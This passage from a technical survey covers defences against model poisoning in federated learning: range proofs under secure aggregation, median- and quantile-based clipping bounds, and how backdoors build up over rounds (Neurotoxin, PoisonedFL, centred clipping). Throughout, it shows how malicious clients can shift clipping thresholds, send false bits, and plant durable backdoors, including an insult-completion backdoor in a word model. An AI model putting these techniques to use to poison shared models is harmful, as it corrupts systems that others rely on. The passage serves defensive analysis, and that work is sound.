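Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so clients have to prove that theirs fit the bound. In 2019 Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs for this, but noted that making them efficient was still a research problem. A range proof shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing anything else about it. Lycklama and colleagues built their system, RoFL, around such proofs. It works roughly like this:

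1. Each client shortens its own update to fit the bound. It then sends a commitment to every entry, which fixes the entry's value without revealing it.
2. The client also sends a proof that the committed update is short enough. For the Euclidean norm, this means proving that the squares of the entries add up to at most M².
3. The server checks the proof. A client that did not shorten its update can't produce a valid one.
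4. The server combines all the commitments and checks that they match the sum it got from secure aggregation. This stops a client from proving that one update is short and then submitting another.

Step 4 relies on a property of the commitments. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes the type used in RoFL, the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a value x, the client picks a random number r and computes gˣ · hʳ, where g and h are public. Multiplying the commitments to x₁ and x₂ gives

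gˣ¹ · hʳ¹ · gˣ² · hʳ² = gˣ¹⁺ˣ² · hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

which is a commitment to x₁ + x₂. The server can therefore add up the hidden values without seeing them. RoFL adds a further term to each commitment so that the server can check the random numbers as well.

The proofs use Bulletproofs, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. The time to create and check a proof grows in proportion to the model, though, and the client has to do its share of this work on a phone. Lycklama and colleagues reduce this work by checking many proofs together and by cutting the number of values to check. They report that RoFL can handle models of the size companies deploy.

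Clipping suits this setting better than most other defenses. Krum has to compare clients' updates with one another, and doing that while the updates stay hidden would require general-purpose secure computation, which Lycklama and colleagues consider too inefficient. Using several servers to check updates would be more efficient, but clients would have to trust the servers not to pool their information. RoFL and Armadillo need only one server.

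Secure aggregation makes the clipping bound M harder to choose. Sun and colleagues could compare each bound with the norms of honest clients' updates, but a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't do this unless clients provide information about their norms.

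## Thresholds computed from client norms, and how attackers move them

The clipping bound M is even harder to choose because honest norms change during training. An adaptive threshold tracks these changes by recomputing the bound, and one version works under secure aggregation by having each client send a single bit. But clients supply the values used to compute the bound, so a malicious client can influence the bound applied to its own updates.

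### Why a fixed bound goes out of date

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tracked the average norm of honest updates on three datasets and found that it fell as training progressed. A bound that fits the early rounds is therefore loose later, when an attacker can send an update several times as long as a typical honest one. In experiments on traffic from smart-home devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but left the model with 0% main-task accuracy. A fixed bound of 10 let backdoor accuracy reach 100% once the attacker had poisoned at least 35% of its training data. A bound recomputed every round kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

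Norms don't always fall, though. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) reproduces the thresholds that an adaptive method followed on six federated tasks. Some rose, some fell, and some did both, so a server can't simply lower M on a schedule.

The six tasks come from Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*. The fixed bounds they chose for comparison ranged from 0.22 to 0.95 on one task and from 16 to 135 on another. They note that norms depend on the network, the loss, the amount of data on each device and the clients' learning rate, so a bound that works for one model is little help in choosing a bound for another.

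### The median norm of the round

FLAME, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, uses the median. Each round goes like this:

1. The server filters the clients by direction and keeps one cluster containing more than half of them.
2. It computes the norms of all m updates, including the rejected ones, and takes their median as the bound, S.
3. It clips the accepted updates to S and averages them.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new global model, with a standard deviation of λS for a small fixed λ.

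This is a tight bound, since it normally shortens about half of the honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, and they describe the bound as one that "can not be influenced by the adversary". That is too strong, as a small example shows. Suppose eight honest clients send updates with these norms:

0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4

The median of the eight honest clients' norms is 1.25, halfway between the fourth and fifth values. If three malicious clients submit updates with enormous norms, the median becomes the sixth of eleven values, 1.5, which raises the bound by 20%. If their norms are close to zero instead, the median is 1.1, which lowers the bound by 12%.

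An attacker with fewer than half of the clients can't move the median outside the range of honest norms, because it would need to fill the middle of the sorted list and everything on one side of it. But that range can be wide. Seven malicious clients alongside the same eight honest ones could set the bound as high as 2.4 or as low as 0.8, the largest and smallest honest norms. With an eighth malicious client, the attacker controls half of the clients and can raise the median without limit.

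Raising the bound lets malicious clients move the global model further. Three malicious clients among eleven can move it by at most 3 × 1.25 / 11 = 0.34 if the bound stays at 1.25, and by at most 0.41 if they raise it to 1.5. This 20% gain will rarely determine whether a backdoor works. The seven-client attack is more serious because it nearly doubles the bound, and Sun and colleagues' digit backdoor failed at a bound of 3 but worked at 5.

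An attacker that inflates its update's norm still contributes to the round, because the server clips the update to the bound S. One oversized update therefore both raises the bound and is applied at the maximum length. If the server rejected long updates instead of clipping them, the attacker would lose its contribution for that round. To lower the median, a client has to send a tiny update, which contributes little to the model, so this tactic serves to slow training rather than to plant a backdoor.

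FLAME's first step filters updates only by direction, so it doesn't prevent attackers from inflating the median norm, which sets the clipping bound. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately include the norms of rejected updates in the median, so that it still reflects honest clients if the filter wrongly removes some of them. But this means an attacker could use some of its clients only to inflate the median, with updates in any direction, while others carry the backdoor and try to pass the filter.

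### Taking the median after filtering

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes FedDAB, a defence that filters updates before computing the clipping threshold. The filter gives each update two scores. The first is its average cosine similarity to the other updates. The second measures how often the signs of its largest entries agree with the majority of clients, taking recent rounds into account. The server drops any client that is too far from the median on either score and clips the remaining updates to the median of their norms.

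Clients that fail the filter can't inflate FedDAB's bound. FedDAB also adds a term to each client's loss that is meant to make honest updates more alike in direction and size. If this works, it narrows the range within which an attacker can move the median.

The filter can remove honest clients and keep malicious ones. By default, it drops any client at least one standard deviation from the median on either score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about a third of clients would fail each check even without an attack. If five of the eight honest clients in the example failed while all three malicious ones passed, the attacker would control half of the remaining clients and could raise the bound as far as it liked.

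FedDAB's robustness theorem doesn't rule this out. It limits how far the aggregated update can be from the honest average if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and the filter keeps at least K − 2K_m clients, where K is the number of clients and K_m the number of malicious ones. With 20 clients and 6 attackers, the default setting in the experiments, the filter could keep as few as 8 clients, including all 6 attackers. The limit contains the term 8c², where c is the clipping bound. Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat this term as a constant, but the attackers choose c if all 6 of them are among the 8 clients kept.

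### Means and trimmed means

A server could instead clip to the mean norm, perhaps with a margin, but large values can raise the mean without limit. In the example, the honest mean is 1.39, and three malicious norms of 1,000 raise it to 274. The server then clips the malicious updates to 274, and they can move the global model by about 75, so the bound gives almost no protection. Attackers who submit tiny norms do much less damage, because they can't pull the mean of the eleven norms below 8/11 of the honest mean.

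A trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest norms before averaging. It stays within the range of the honest clients' norms if at most k clients are malicious. Three huge norms raise the bound to 1.64 when k = 3, but when k = 2, one of them remains after trimming and the bound rises to 144.

The table applies the three rules to the same eight honest norms. All of these figures are calculations from the example, not experimental results.

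| Rule | Honest clients only | Three malicious norms of 1,000 | Three malicious norms near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 3) | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| Mean | 1.39 | 274 | 1.01 |

The median moves least when attackers inflate their norms. To use it, the server only has to assume that attackers are a minority.

*A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FLAC, a defence that uses a threshold based on the mean. The server first removes suspicious clients by clustering. For each parameter, it then takes the mean over the remaining clients and adds three standard deviations. The threshold is the norm of the resulting vector.

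One extreme client can raise a threshold set three standard deviations above the mean, because it inflates the standard deviation as well as shifting the mean. Suppose ten clients remain and one sends a vector so long that the other nine are negligible. In a parameter where that client's value is x, the mean is x/10 and the standard deviation is 3|x|/10. The threshold vector's entry is x if x is positive and 0.8|x| if x is negative. With equal numbers of positive and negative values, the threshold is about 91% of the malicious vector's length, however long that vector is.

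FLAC's protection against inflated vectors therefore depends on its clustering, which compares the directions of whole models and of recent changes to them. A huge update can make the model's direction differ from the others, so the server may well remove it before it affects the threshold. Yuan and colleagues expect only a few malicious clients to get past this step, but when ten clients remain, one malicious client is enough to affect the threshold.

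### A running quantile from one bit per client

To compute the median or mean, the server must know individual norms or work on them in encrypted form. Andrew and colleagues use much less information to keep a running estimate of a chosen quantile q of the norms. Setting q = 0.5 aims for the median, and q = 0.9 aims for a bound that covers 90% of updates.

The server sends the current bound M to the clients along with the model. Each client trains, checks whether its update's norm is at most M, and reports 1 if it is and 0 if not. It then clips its own update and sends it. The server averages the bits to get b, the fraction of clients within the bound, and sets

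M_new = M · exp(−η_C · (b − q))

where η_C is a step size, which Andrew and colleagues set to 0.2 in their experiments. If too many clients are within the bound, b is greater than q and M shrinks. If too few are, M grows. It stops moving, on average, when b = q.

Multiplying M rather than adding to it lets the rule recover quickly from a bad starting value. Andrew and colleagues deliberately start M low, at 0.1, because a high starting value would add a lot of noise to the early model. If q = 0.5 and every update exceeds the bound, M grows by about 10.5% per round (a factor of exp(0.1)) and takes about 23 rounds to grow tenfold.

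The bits reveal something about each client's data, so the server adds noise to their sum. With 100 clients per round, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 5, which shifts b by about 0.05 in a typical round. To keep the same overall privacy guarantee, the server needs only about 0.5% more noise on the updates. On five of the six tasks, tracking the median worked as well as the best fixed bound chosen in hindsight. That comparison covers accuracy and privacy, and assumes that clients report honestly.

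The rule suits secure aggregation because the server uses only the sum of the bits. FLAME's median is far harder to compute on hidden updates. It requires two servers that don't share their data, and one round with 32 clients and an 11-million-parameter network takes about four hours.

### What false bits do

A malicious client can report whichever bit it likes. The effect on the bound follows from the update rule, by analysis rather than experiment. Let f be the average share of bits from malicious clients, and H the fraction of honest clients whose norms are within the bound.

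To raise the bound, malicious clients always report 0. The average bit is then b = (1 − f) · H. The bound settles where b = q, so

H = q / (1 − f)

To lower the bound, they always report 1. The average bit is then b = f + (1 − f) · H, and the bound settles where

H = (q − f) / (1 − f)

With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the bound settles at a value that covers 55.6% or 44.4% of honest clients instead of 50%, depending on which way the attackers push it. With the eight honest norms from before and three lying clients, f is 3/11, or 0.273, and the two fractions are 68.8% and 31.3%. The corresponding bounds are 1.5 and 1.1, the same as when three clients distort an ordinary median.

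An attacker can shift FLAME's median at once, but the shift disappears in the next round unless malicious clients take part again. The running estimate moves more slowly, and its shifts carry over into later rounds. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, false zeros initially raise M by only about 1% per round, and even if every client lied, M couldn't change by more than about 10% in one round. The effect is negligible for a large phone network. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the bound settles at a value that covers 50.005% of honest clients.

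A client can also lie about the bit in either direction without shrinking its update. To lower an ordinary median, a client has to send a tiny update and give up its contribution, but here it can report 1 and still send an update of almost length M. To raise the bound, it can report 0 and send an update of exactly length M, just as an honest client would after clipping a longer one. The server couldn't tell a lying client from an honest one even if it saw every update and every bit. A cryptographic proof that the submitted update is short enough doesn't help, since the bit describes the update before clipping.

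### When the bound never settles

A fraction can't be greater than 1 or less than 0, so the equations for H don't always have a solution.

If f is greater than 1 − q, malicious clients can keep raising the bound M indefinitely. For example, with q = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the average bit is only 0.8 even when every honest client is within the bound. Because this average is below q, the server multiplies M by at least exp(0.02), or about 1.02, in every round, so M doubles about every 35 rounds.

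If the attackers' share of clients, f, is greater than the target quantile, q, they can shrink the clipping bound, M, towards zero by always sending a bit of 1, which reports that their update is within the bound. With q = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the average bit never falls below 0.2, so M drops by at least 2% per round until honest clients have almost no influence on the model.

When the clipping threshold is the q-quantile of client norms, an attacker who controls more than a fraction 1 − q of those norms can raise the threshold as far as they want, and one who controls more than a fraction q can lower it as far as they want. Both fractions are 50% at the median, and any other quantile makes one direction easier.

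A server may have good reasons to choose a high quantile. Shulgin proves that clipping at a fixed quantile can make training stop in the wrong place. In Shulgin's example, a model has one parameter, x, whose best value is 0 for 70% of the data and −1 for the other 30%. With squared-error losses, the best overall value is −0.3. Near x = 0, the majority's gradients are close to zero while the minority's are close to 1. A bound at the 70th percentile is then close to zero, so clipping shrinks the minority's gradients to almost nothing, and training stops at 0. Honest clients with unusual data could lose their influence in the same way.

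To remove the clipping bias for honest clients, Shulgin proposes raising the quantile q towards 1 during training. When the gradients' variance is bounded, the gap 1 − q should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. If a federated server used this schedule with a gap of exactly 1/√t, q would reach 0.98 in round 2,500 and 0.99 in round 10,000. Malicious clients supplying 2% of the bits could then keep raising the bound from round 2,500 on. The bound would rise slowly, by about 0.2% per round by round 10,000, but honest clients couldn't stop it. The schedule therefore also reduces the number of malicious clients needed to defeat the bound.

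### Shrinking long updates to the shortest norm

Attackers can't inflate their updates without a drawback if clipping penalises long updates. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty in ABBR, a framework that speeds up filters such as FLAME's when the servers compute on hidden updates. ABBR compresses each update to a few thousand numbers with a random projection, which preserves lengths to within about 5%, and runs the filter on the compressed updates. The compression can cause the filter to accept some malicious updates, so a second step limits the damage.

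The clipping step uses two bounds, the median norm of all client updates in the round (S₁) and the smallest norm (S₂). An accepted update with a norm of at most S₁ stays unchanged, while a longer one is scaled down to S₂. An attacker who inflates its update past S₁ therefore has no more influence than the client with the shortest update.

In experiments this worked well against attackers who sent long updates. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold, a filter that reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other, accepted every malicious update with or without ABBR. With ABBR's two bounds, backdoor accuracy still fell from 92% to 2.7% under constrain-and-scale and from 88.2% to 9.1% under an edge-case attack. Main-task accuracy rose in both cases.

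But the smallest norm is a poor choice of bound, because a single client can set it. Suppose one malicious client joins the eight honest ones and returns the global model unchanged. Its update has norm 0, so S₂ = 0. The median of the nine norms is 1.2. The updates with norms 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4 exceed the median, so they are scaled to zero, while the other four honest updates are unchanged. The filter doesn't prevent this, because ABBR takes the minimum over all clients in the round, including those it rejects. An honest client whose training failed could have the same effect.

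Even without an attack, the rule gives the client with norm 2.4 less influence than the client with norm 1.0, because S₂ is 0.8 when only the eight honest clients take part.

A second malicious client can take advantage of the empty update. Suppose it sends a backdoored update of norm 1.2, exactly the median of the ten norms, and the filter accepts it along with all the honest updates. The server leaves it at full length, and it makes up 23% of the total length of all updates, compared with 12% if the server had clipped everything to the median. The attacker has to estimate the median fairly accurately, since an update slightly above it would also shrink to zero.

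Zhang, Fang and colleagues tested ABBR with FLAME's filter on 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, using two attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Both attacks are designed to reduce accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, by pushing the average as far as possible from the honest one. The second keeps its updates within the median norm. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.2% and 81.3%, almost the same as under the original FLAME. Neither attack involves a tiny update, so neither tests the weakness of S₂. Replacing the minimum with, say, the 25th percentile would at least force the attacker to use several clients.

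### Noise that follows the threshold

FLAME and the method of Andrew and colleagues both add noise in proportion to the bound, so an attacker who changes the bound also changes the amount of noise. Nguyen and colleagues set λ, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the bound, to 0.001 for images and word prediction and to 0.01 for device traffic. With a bound of 1.25 and λ = 0.001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.00125. Over the 2.7 million parameters of an image classifier, this noise forms a random vector of length about 2, which is longer than any single clipped update.

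If malicious clients raise the median from 1.25 to 1.5, the noise and the longest update they can send both grow by 20%, so they gain nothing relative to the noise. The added noise does obscure more of the short updates from honest clients, because those updates don't grow with it. If malicious clients lower the median to 1.1, the server adds 12% less noise, which might help a backdoor already in the global model survive.

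Noise also gives a backdoor attacker a reason not to push an unprotected threshold too far. A mean of 274 would make the noise 200 times as large as usual, and main-task accuracy would probably collapse. The same would eventually happen with a quantile that never settles. The sabotage would then be obvious, when the attacker wanted to hide a backdoor. If the server clips without adding noise, raising the threshold doesn't cause this visible loss of accuracy.

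### What the published tests cover

FLAME tests several attacks tailored to its own defence. In one, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and poisoned varying shares of their data to fill the gap between honest and malicious models. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with the full defence. In other tests, the attackers planted several backdoors at once or added noise to their models to confuse the clustering, and backdoor accuracy again stayed at 0%. All of these attacks target the filter, and none coordinates norms to shift the median.

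Nguyen and colleagues tested bounds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the median, and judged the median the best compromise. These tests give some idea of how well the defence works when the bound is misplaced, but an attacker who controls nearly half of the clients could move the bound beyond that range, as the seven clients in the example did.

FedDAB's main comparison includes four attacks, one of which uses projected training, the natural way to test a norm bound. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues set the projection radius to the norm of the entire global model, which is normally much larger than the norm of an update. On the FMNIST image dataset under plain averaging, the projected attack reached backdoor accuracies of 92.38%, 95.28% and 98.32% with 30%, 40% and 50% of clients malicious. Ordinary data poisoning produced exactly the same three figures, which suggests that the projection never took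 effect. FedDAB held the projected attack below 4%, but that mostly repeats its result against ordinary poisoning. A radius close to the median honest norm would have tested the bound properly, as would a few clients that inflated their norms to raise it.

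## Spreading a backdoor over many training rounds

Even a well-chosen bound, fixed or adaptive, only caps the attacker's influence at zM/m per round. An attacker who keeps pushing the model in roughly the same direction can build up a larger change than any single update could make, unless honest training undoes each push before the next.

### A toy model of accumulation and forgetting

A toy model helps to show which quantities matter. It is an illustration, not an experimental result. Let x be the distance that malicious updates have moved the global model in the direction of the backdoor. Each attack adds s to x, and honest training removes a fraction λ of x in every round. If the attacker takes part once every k rounds, x rises until the amount lost between attacks equals s. Its peak, right after an attack, then tends to

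s / (1 − (1 − λ)^k)

With M = 2, one malicious client among ten can add at most s = 0.2. If honest training removes 2% of x per round, the formula gives these values:

| Rounds between attacks (k) | Peak of x | x just before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

An attacker who takes part in every round eventually builds up 50 times the effect of a single push. One who takes part every 100 rounds gains almost nothing from repetition, because each push has nearly disappeared before the next. Suppose the backdoor works once x reaches 1. An attacker reaches that level in six rounds by attacking every round, but never reaches it by attacking every 100 rounds. Attacking every ten rounds takes 13 attacks to reach it, and the backdoor then stops working again between attacks.

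For any k, x reaches about 90% of its final peak within roughly 115 rounds. Later attacks mostly replace what honest training removes, so x grows little after that. It would grow without limit only if λ were zero.

This is a heavily simplified model. The real rate of forgetting changes during training and depends on the backdoor. The attacker retrains from a new global model each time, so successive updates may point in different directions. Backdoor accuracy also isn't proportional to x, since the global model might show no sign of the backdoor until x passes some threshold and then quickly begin to show it.

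### How often the attacker takes part

Researchers schedule attacks in two ways. In a fixed-frequency attack, one malicious client takes part at regular intervals. Under random sampling, a fixed share of all clients is malicious and the server picks clients at random, so a round may contain several malicious clients or none. Sun and colleagues matched the two schedules by setting the interval to 1/(εm) rounds, where ε is the malicious share and m is the number of clients per round. With 30 clients per round, a share of 3.3% corresponds to an attack in every round and 0.33% to one in every ten. Random sampling at 3.3% would leave more than a third of rounds with no malicious client and about a quarter with two or more.

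The two schedules gave similar results, though the fixed one was slightly more effective. One likely reason is that malicious clients in the same round split a single update between them, so in the attack without a norm bound, two malicious clients in a round achieved no more than one. Sun and colleagues used the fixed schedule for their other tests because it favours the attacker and makes each attack's effect easier to see.

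The experiment compared the two malicious shares without a bound and with a loose bound of 10. The attack depended heavily on the malicious share and weakened once that share fell below 1%. This agrees with the toy model, where attacking every ten rounds instead of every round cuts the peak by a factor of nine. Forgetting was probably fast in this experiment because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked digits.

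Wang and colleagues varied the attack frequency much more widely for their edge-case backdoors, from every round to one round in every hundred. In separate runs with random sampling, they varied the share of malicious clients from 0.5% to 5%. Rarer attacks planted the backdoor more slowly, but even at a very low frequency it kept getting stronger if training ran long enough.

With λ = 0.02, the toy model gives the opposite result for an attack every 100 rounds. The likely explanation is that honest clients have no examples that contradict an edge-case backdoor, so their training hardly weakens it. Lowering λ to 0.001 raises the peak for k = 100 from 0.23 to 2.1. Wang and colleagues also started from partly trained models, with 77.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88% on digits, and honest updates tend to overwrite less at that stage than at the beginning. A low attack frequency therefore protects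 the model much less when honest data doesn't contradict the backdoor than when it does.

The number of malicious clients matters for the same reason. In the 2026 comparison by Lian and colleagues, the server would select a single malicious client about once every ten rounds, but with fourteen malicious clients it would select an average of 1.4 per round. Some of the gain from adding attackers may come from leaving less time for honest training between attacks.

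### How long a backdoor lasts

Forgetting is easiest to see when the attacker acts once and then stops. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors in a single round, with no norm bound, and followed them for the next 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy started near 100% and fell gradually, at different rates for different backdoors. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than one triggered by green cars, possibly because green cars resemble more of the honest clients' data. Word-prediction backdoors faded faster when the trigger was a common phrase or the target was a rare word. Even a poor backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds.

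Timing also made a large difference. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and planted the same backdoor at different points. It soon disappeared if they planted it in the very early rounds, but tended to last a long time if they planted it after round 1,000, when the model was converging. Early in training, honest clients all learn the same common patterns, so their updates reinforce one another. Later, their updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's own data and overwrite less of the backdoor. In the toy model, λ falls during training, so an attacker who waits gets more effect from the same push.

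On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then recovered, so researchers who stop measuring a few rounds after an attack could mistake a temporary drop for the end of the backdoor. The toy model can't reproduce this pattern because x only shrinks between attacks.

The word-prediction model had no such drop. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger words are rare, most rounds don't change their embeddings.

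Without a bound, this durability lets an attacker succeed with very few clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that controlling 0.01% of the Reddit users, about eight people, gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds. Under a tight bound, one such selection would change the model only slightly, and the backdoor would have to survive until the server selected another of the attacker's clients.

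### Using parameters that honest clients rarely change

An attacker can make a backdoor more durable by deliberately placing it where honest clients make few changes. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, turned this idea into a small addition to existing attacks. It relies on the fact that a few parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker does the following:

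1. It takes the change in the global model in the previous round as a forecast of the next honest update.
2. It marks the parameters that changed most, for example the top 1%.
3. It trains on the backdoor as usual, with projection, but sets the gradient to zero for every marked parameter.

The attacker's update changes only parameters that honest clients are unlikely to overwrite. If the attacker avoids too many parameters, the backdoor becomes harder to learn with those that remain.

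Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten text and image tasks. The server always clipped updates, using the smallest bound that did not harm convergence. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds for which its accuracy stayed above 50% after the attacker stopped. The table shows results for next-word prediction on Reddit, where the attacker wanted the model to complete phrases about groups of people with insults.

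| Trigger length | Clients per round | Rounds with an attack | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 10 | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two words | 10 | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One word | 10 | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three words | 100 | 150 | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin helped most with the one-word trigger. A common word appears often in honest clients' data, so without Neurotoxin, the backdoor disappeared in less than half the time it had taken to plant.

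In the test with 100 clients per round, malicious clients sent 150 of the 300,000 updates during training, or 0.05%. That is only five times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. But the attacks seem to have come in consecutive rounds, which random selection would hardly ever produce. If the 150 attacks were spread evenly, they would come once every 20 rounds, leaving much more time for the backdoor to fade between them.

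Pushes also accumulate more when each one lasts longer. In another Reddit test, backdoor accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds with the ordinary attack, while Neurotoxin kept it above 50% for 67 rounds. If accuracy tracked x, which it may not do closely, this would mean forgetting about 6% per round with the ordinary attack and 1% with Neurotoxin. With s = 0.2 and an attack every ten rounds, the toy model would then peak at 0.43 for the ordinary attack and 2.0 for Neurotoxin.

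Zhang and colleagues don't expect Neurotoxin to work where the ordinary attack can't plant even a short-lived backdoor. The 2025 experiments in *DOPA* fit this, since a clipping bound of 1.0 nearly eliminated Neurotoxin's backdoor. The BackFed tests showed that the backdoor also fades faster when the malicious clients hold different data.

A server can also apply only the largest entries of the combined update, which are the ones Neurotoxin avoids. Zhang and colleagues tried such a defence, which weakened the attack on the Reddit dataset but did not stop it. Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one.

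### Pushing the same way every round

Malicious updates from different rounds accumulate only if they push the model in similar directions. The clearest test of this comes from research on untargeted attacks, which try to ruin the model's overall accuracy. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) studied an existing attack called ALIE, short for "A Little Is Enough". Each malicious client sends the average of the honest updates, with each parameter shifted by a small multiple of its standard deviation across those updates. The shift is small enough to hide among ordinary differences between clients.

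Consecutive shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so they pointed in almost the same direction. Özfatura and colleagues then reversed the sign of the shift in every other round without changing its size. The original attack did serious damage against a server that used a trimmed mean, but the model converged normally when the signs alternated, so almost all of the damage came from shifts accumulating over rounds.

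*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that other untargeted attacks partly cancel themselves out. It measured how often an attack reversed the direction in which it pushed a parameter from one round to the next. For two attacks on a digit classifier, this reversal rate was above 35% for one and above 40% for the other in roughly the last 1,500 rounds. The rate for one of them, the Fang attack, was only about 10% in most of the first 1,000 rounds. The model's error was high during that period and fell as the reversal rate rose.

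A simple calculation shows roughly how much sign flips reduce the attacker's progress. Suppose there is no forgetting and each push has length 0.2, with every parameter changing by the same magnitude. A hundred pushes move the model by 20 if the signs stay constant, but by only about 2.4 if each sign has an independent 40% chance of flipping from one round to the next.

Xie and colleagues propose PoisonedFL, an attack in which the attacker randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. Only the sizes of the changes vary. The attacker estimates from the previous round how large honest changes are in each parameter, and imitates them. It then checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds more often than chance would explain. If not, the server has probably been filtering out the malicious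 updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

The table shows the error rate on ordinary test data when the server clips each update to a norm bound and there is one fake client for every five honest ones. The Fang attacker had access to all honest updates and the server's rule, while the PoisonedFL attacker had access to neither.

| Dataset | No attack | Fang attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
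| MNIST (digits) | 2.33% | 5.46% | 90.26% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 15.57% | 28.76% | 86.33% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8.26% | 20.75% | 70.72% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 34.99% | 58.00% | 90.02% |
| FEMNIST (letters and digits) | 26.17% | 30.54% | 95.54% |

On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, at least one older attack did as well as PoisonedFL. Even when the attacker multiplied its update by a very large factor, clipping did not stop the attack, because the server shortened the update but kept its direction.

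These results don't apply directly to backdoors. Moving the model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, but a backdoor attacker has to move it in a particular direction and keep main-task accuracy intact. One malicious client in six is also a far higher share than a large phone network is likely to have. A backdoor attacker's updates are already somewhat consistent because it trains towards the same behaviour each time, but these experiments don't measure how consistent they are.

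A server that can follow individual clients could look for updates whose signs never change. When Xie and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it identified the fake clients accurately. They then had each fake client flip a random selection of signs and make those changes tiny. Once the clients flipped more than about 8% of the signs, detection failed completely and the attack still worked.

### Lower learning rates, larger pools and a limit on the total

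Lowering the server learning rate η shortens both the malicious pushes and the honest updates that undo them. In the toy model, halving η halves s and roughly halves λ. The peak stays at 10 for an attack in every round and falls only from 1.09 to 1.05 for an attack every ten rounds. The backdoor takes about twice as many rounds to build up, but honest learning does too, so the attacker gets twice as many opportunities. A backdoor already in the model also lasts longer.

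A very tight clipping bound likewise only delays the backdoor, as Fenaux and colleagues found in their tests. The delay protects the model only if training ends before the backdoor is established.

Under random selection, larger rounds do not lower the limit on the attacker's average push per round. The push in a single round is at most zM/m, and the average value of z/m is the malicious share of the whole population, ε, so the average push is at most εM. Xie and colleagues varied the fraction of clients in each round from 1% to 100% while keeping the proportion of fake clients the same, and it made almost no difference to their attack. Larger rounds do make the pushes more even, since a malicious client appears more often but has less influence each time.

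Adding honest clients lowers ε if the attacker can't add malicious ones at the same rate. With M = 2 and λ = 0.02, ten malicious clients would keep x at about 1 on average in a population of 1,000, but at about 0.01 in a population of 100,000. However, a group of hospitals can't recruit 100,000 members, and a service that grows by letting anyone join may also make it easier to add fake clients.

The server could instead limit the total distance the model moves during training. Xie and colleagues tested a version of this in which the server rescaled the model's total change since the start of training to a set length. Rescaling reduced the error that PoisonedFL caused, but the error stayed high because rescaling doesn't correct the direction of the change. Learning from honest updates also requires moving the model a long way, so a tight limit would prevent the model from learning its main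 task.

### Giving the server a memory

Clipping with a fixed bound treats each round in isolation, as do Krum and the median. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every such rule has a weakness. Honest updates vary randomly, and malicious clients can hide a small consistent push inside that variation. A rule without memory can't tell whether the same clients are behind the push in every round. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected error stays at least proportional to

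δσ² / μ

no matter how long training continues. Here δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of honest clients' gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The theorem assumes that honest clients' data come from the same distribution and that there are enough malicious clients. It concerns the error on the main task, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

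Their defence combines two kinds of memory. Centred clipping measures each update from a reference point v, usually the previous round's combined update, instead of from zero. An update u becomes

v + min(1, τ / ‖u − v‖) · (u − v)

and the server averages the results. For example, let v = (3, 0) and τ = 1. An update of (3, 5) differs from v by 5, so the server pulls it back to (3, 1). Ordinary clipping with M = 1 would turn it into about (0.51, 0.86) and lose most of the movement that it shares with the previous round.

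The defence also uses momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients:

new average = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · old average

If the random variation is independent from round to round, momentum with β = 0.9 shrinks it to about 23% of its original size. A push that repeats in every round keeps its full length, so it becomes harder to hide. Momentum is essential to the defence, because centred clipping without it still lost a lot of accuracy to attacks that accumulate over time.

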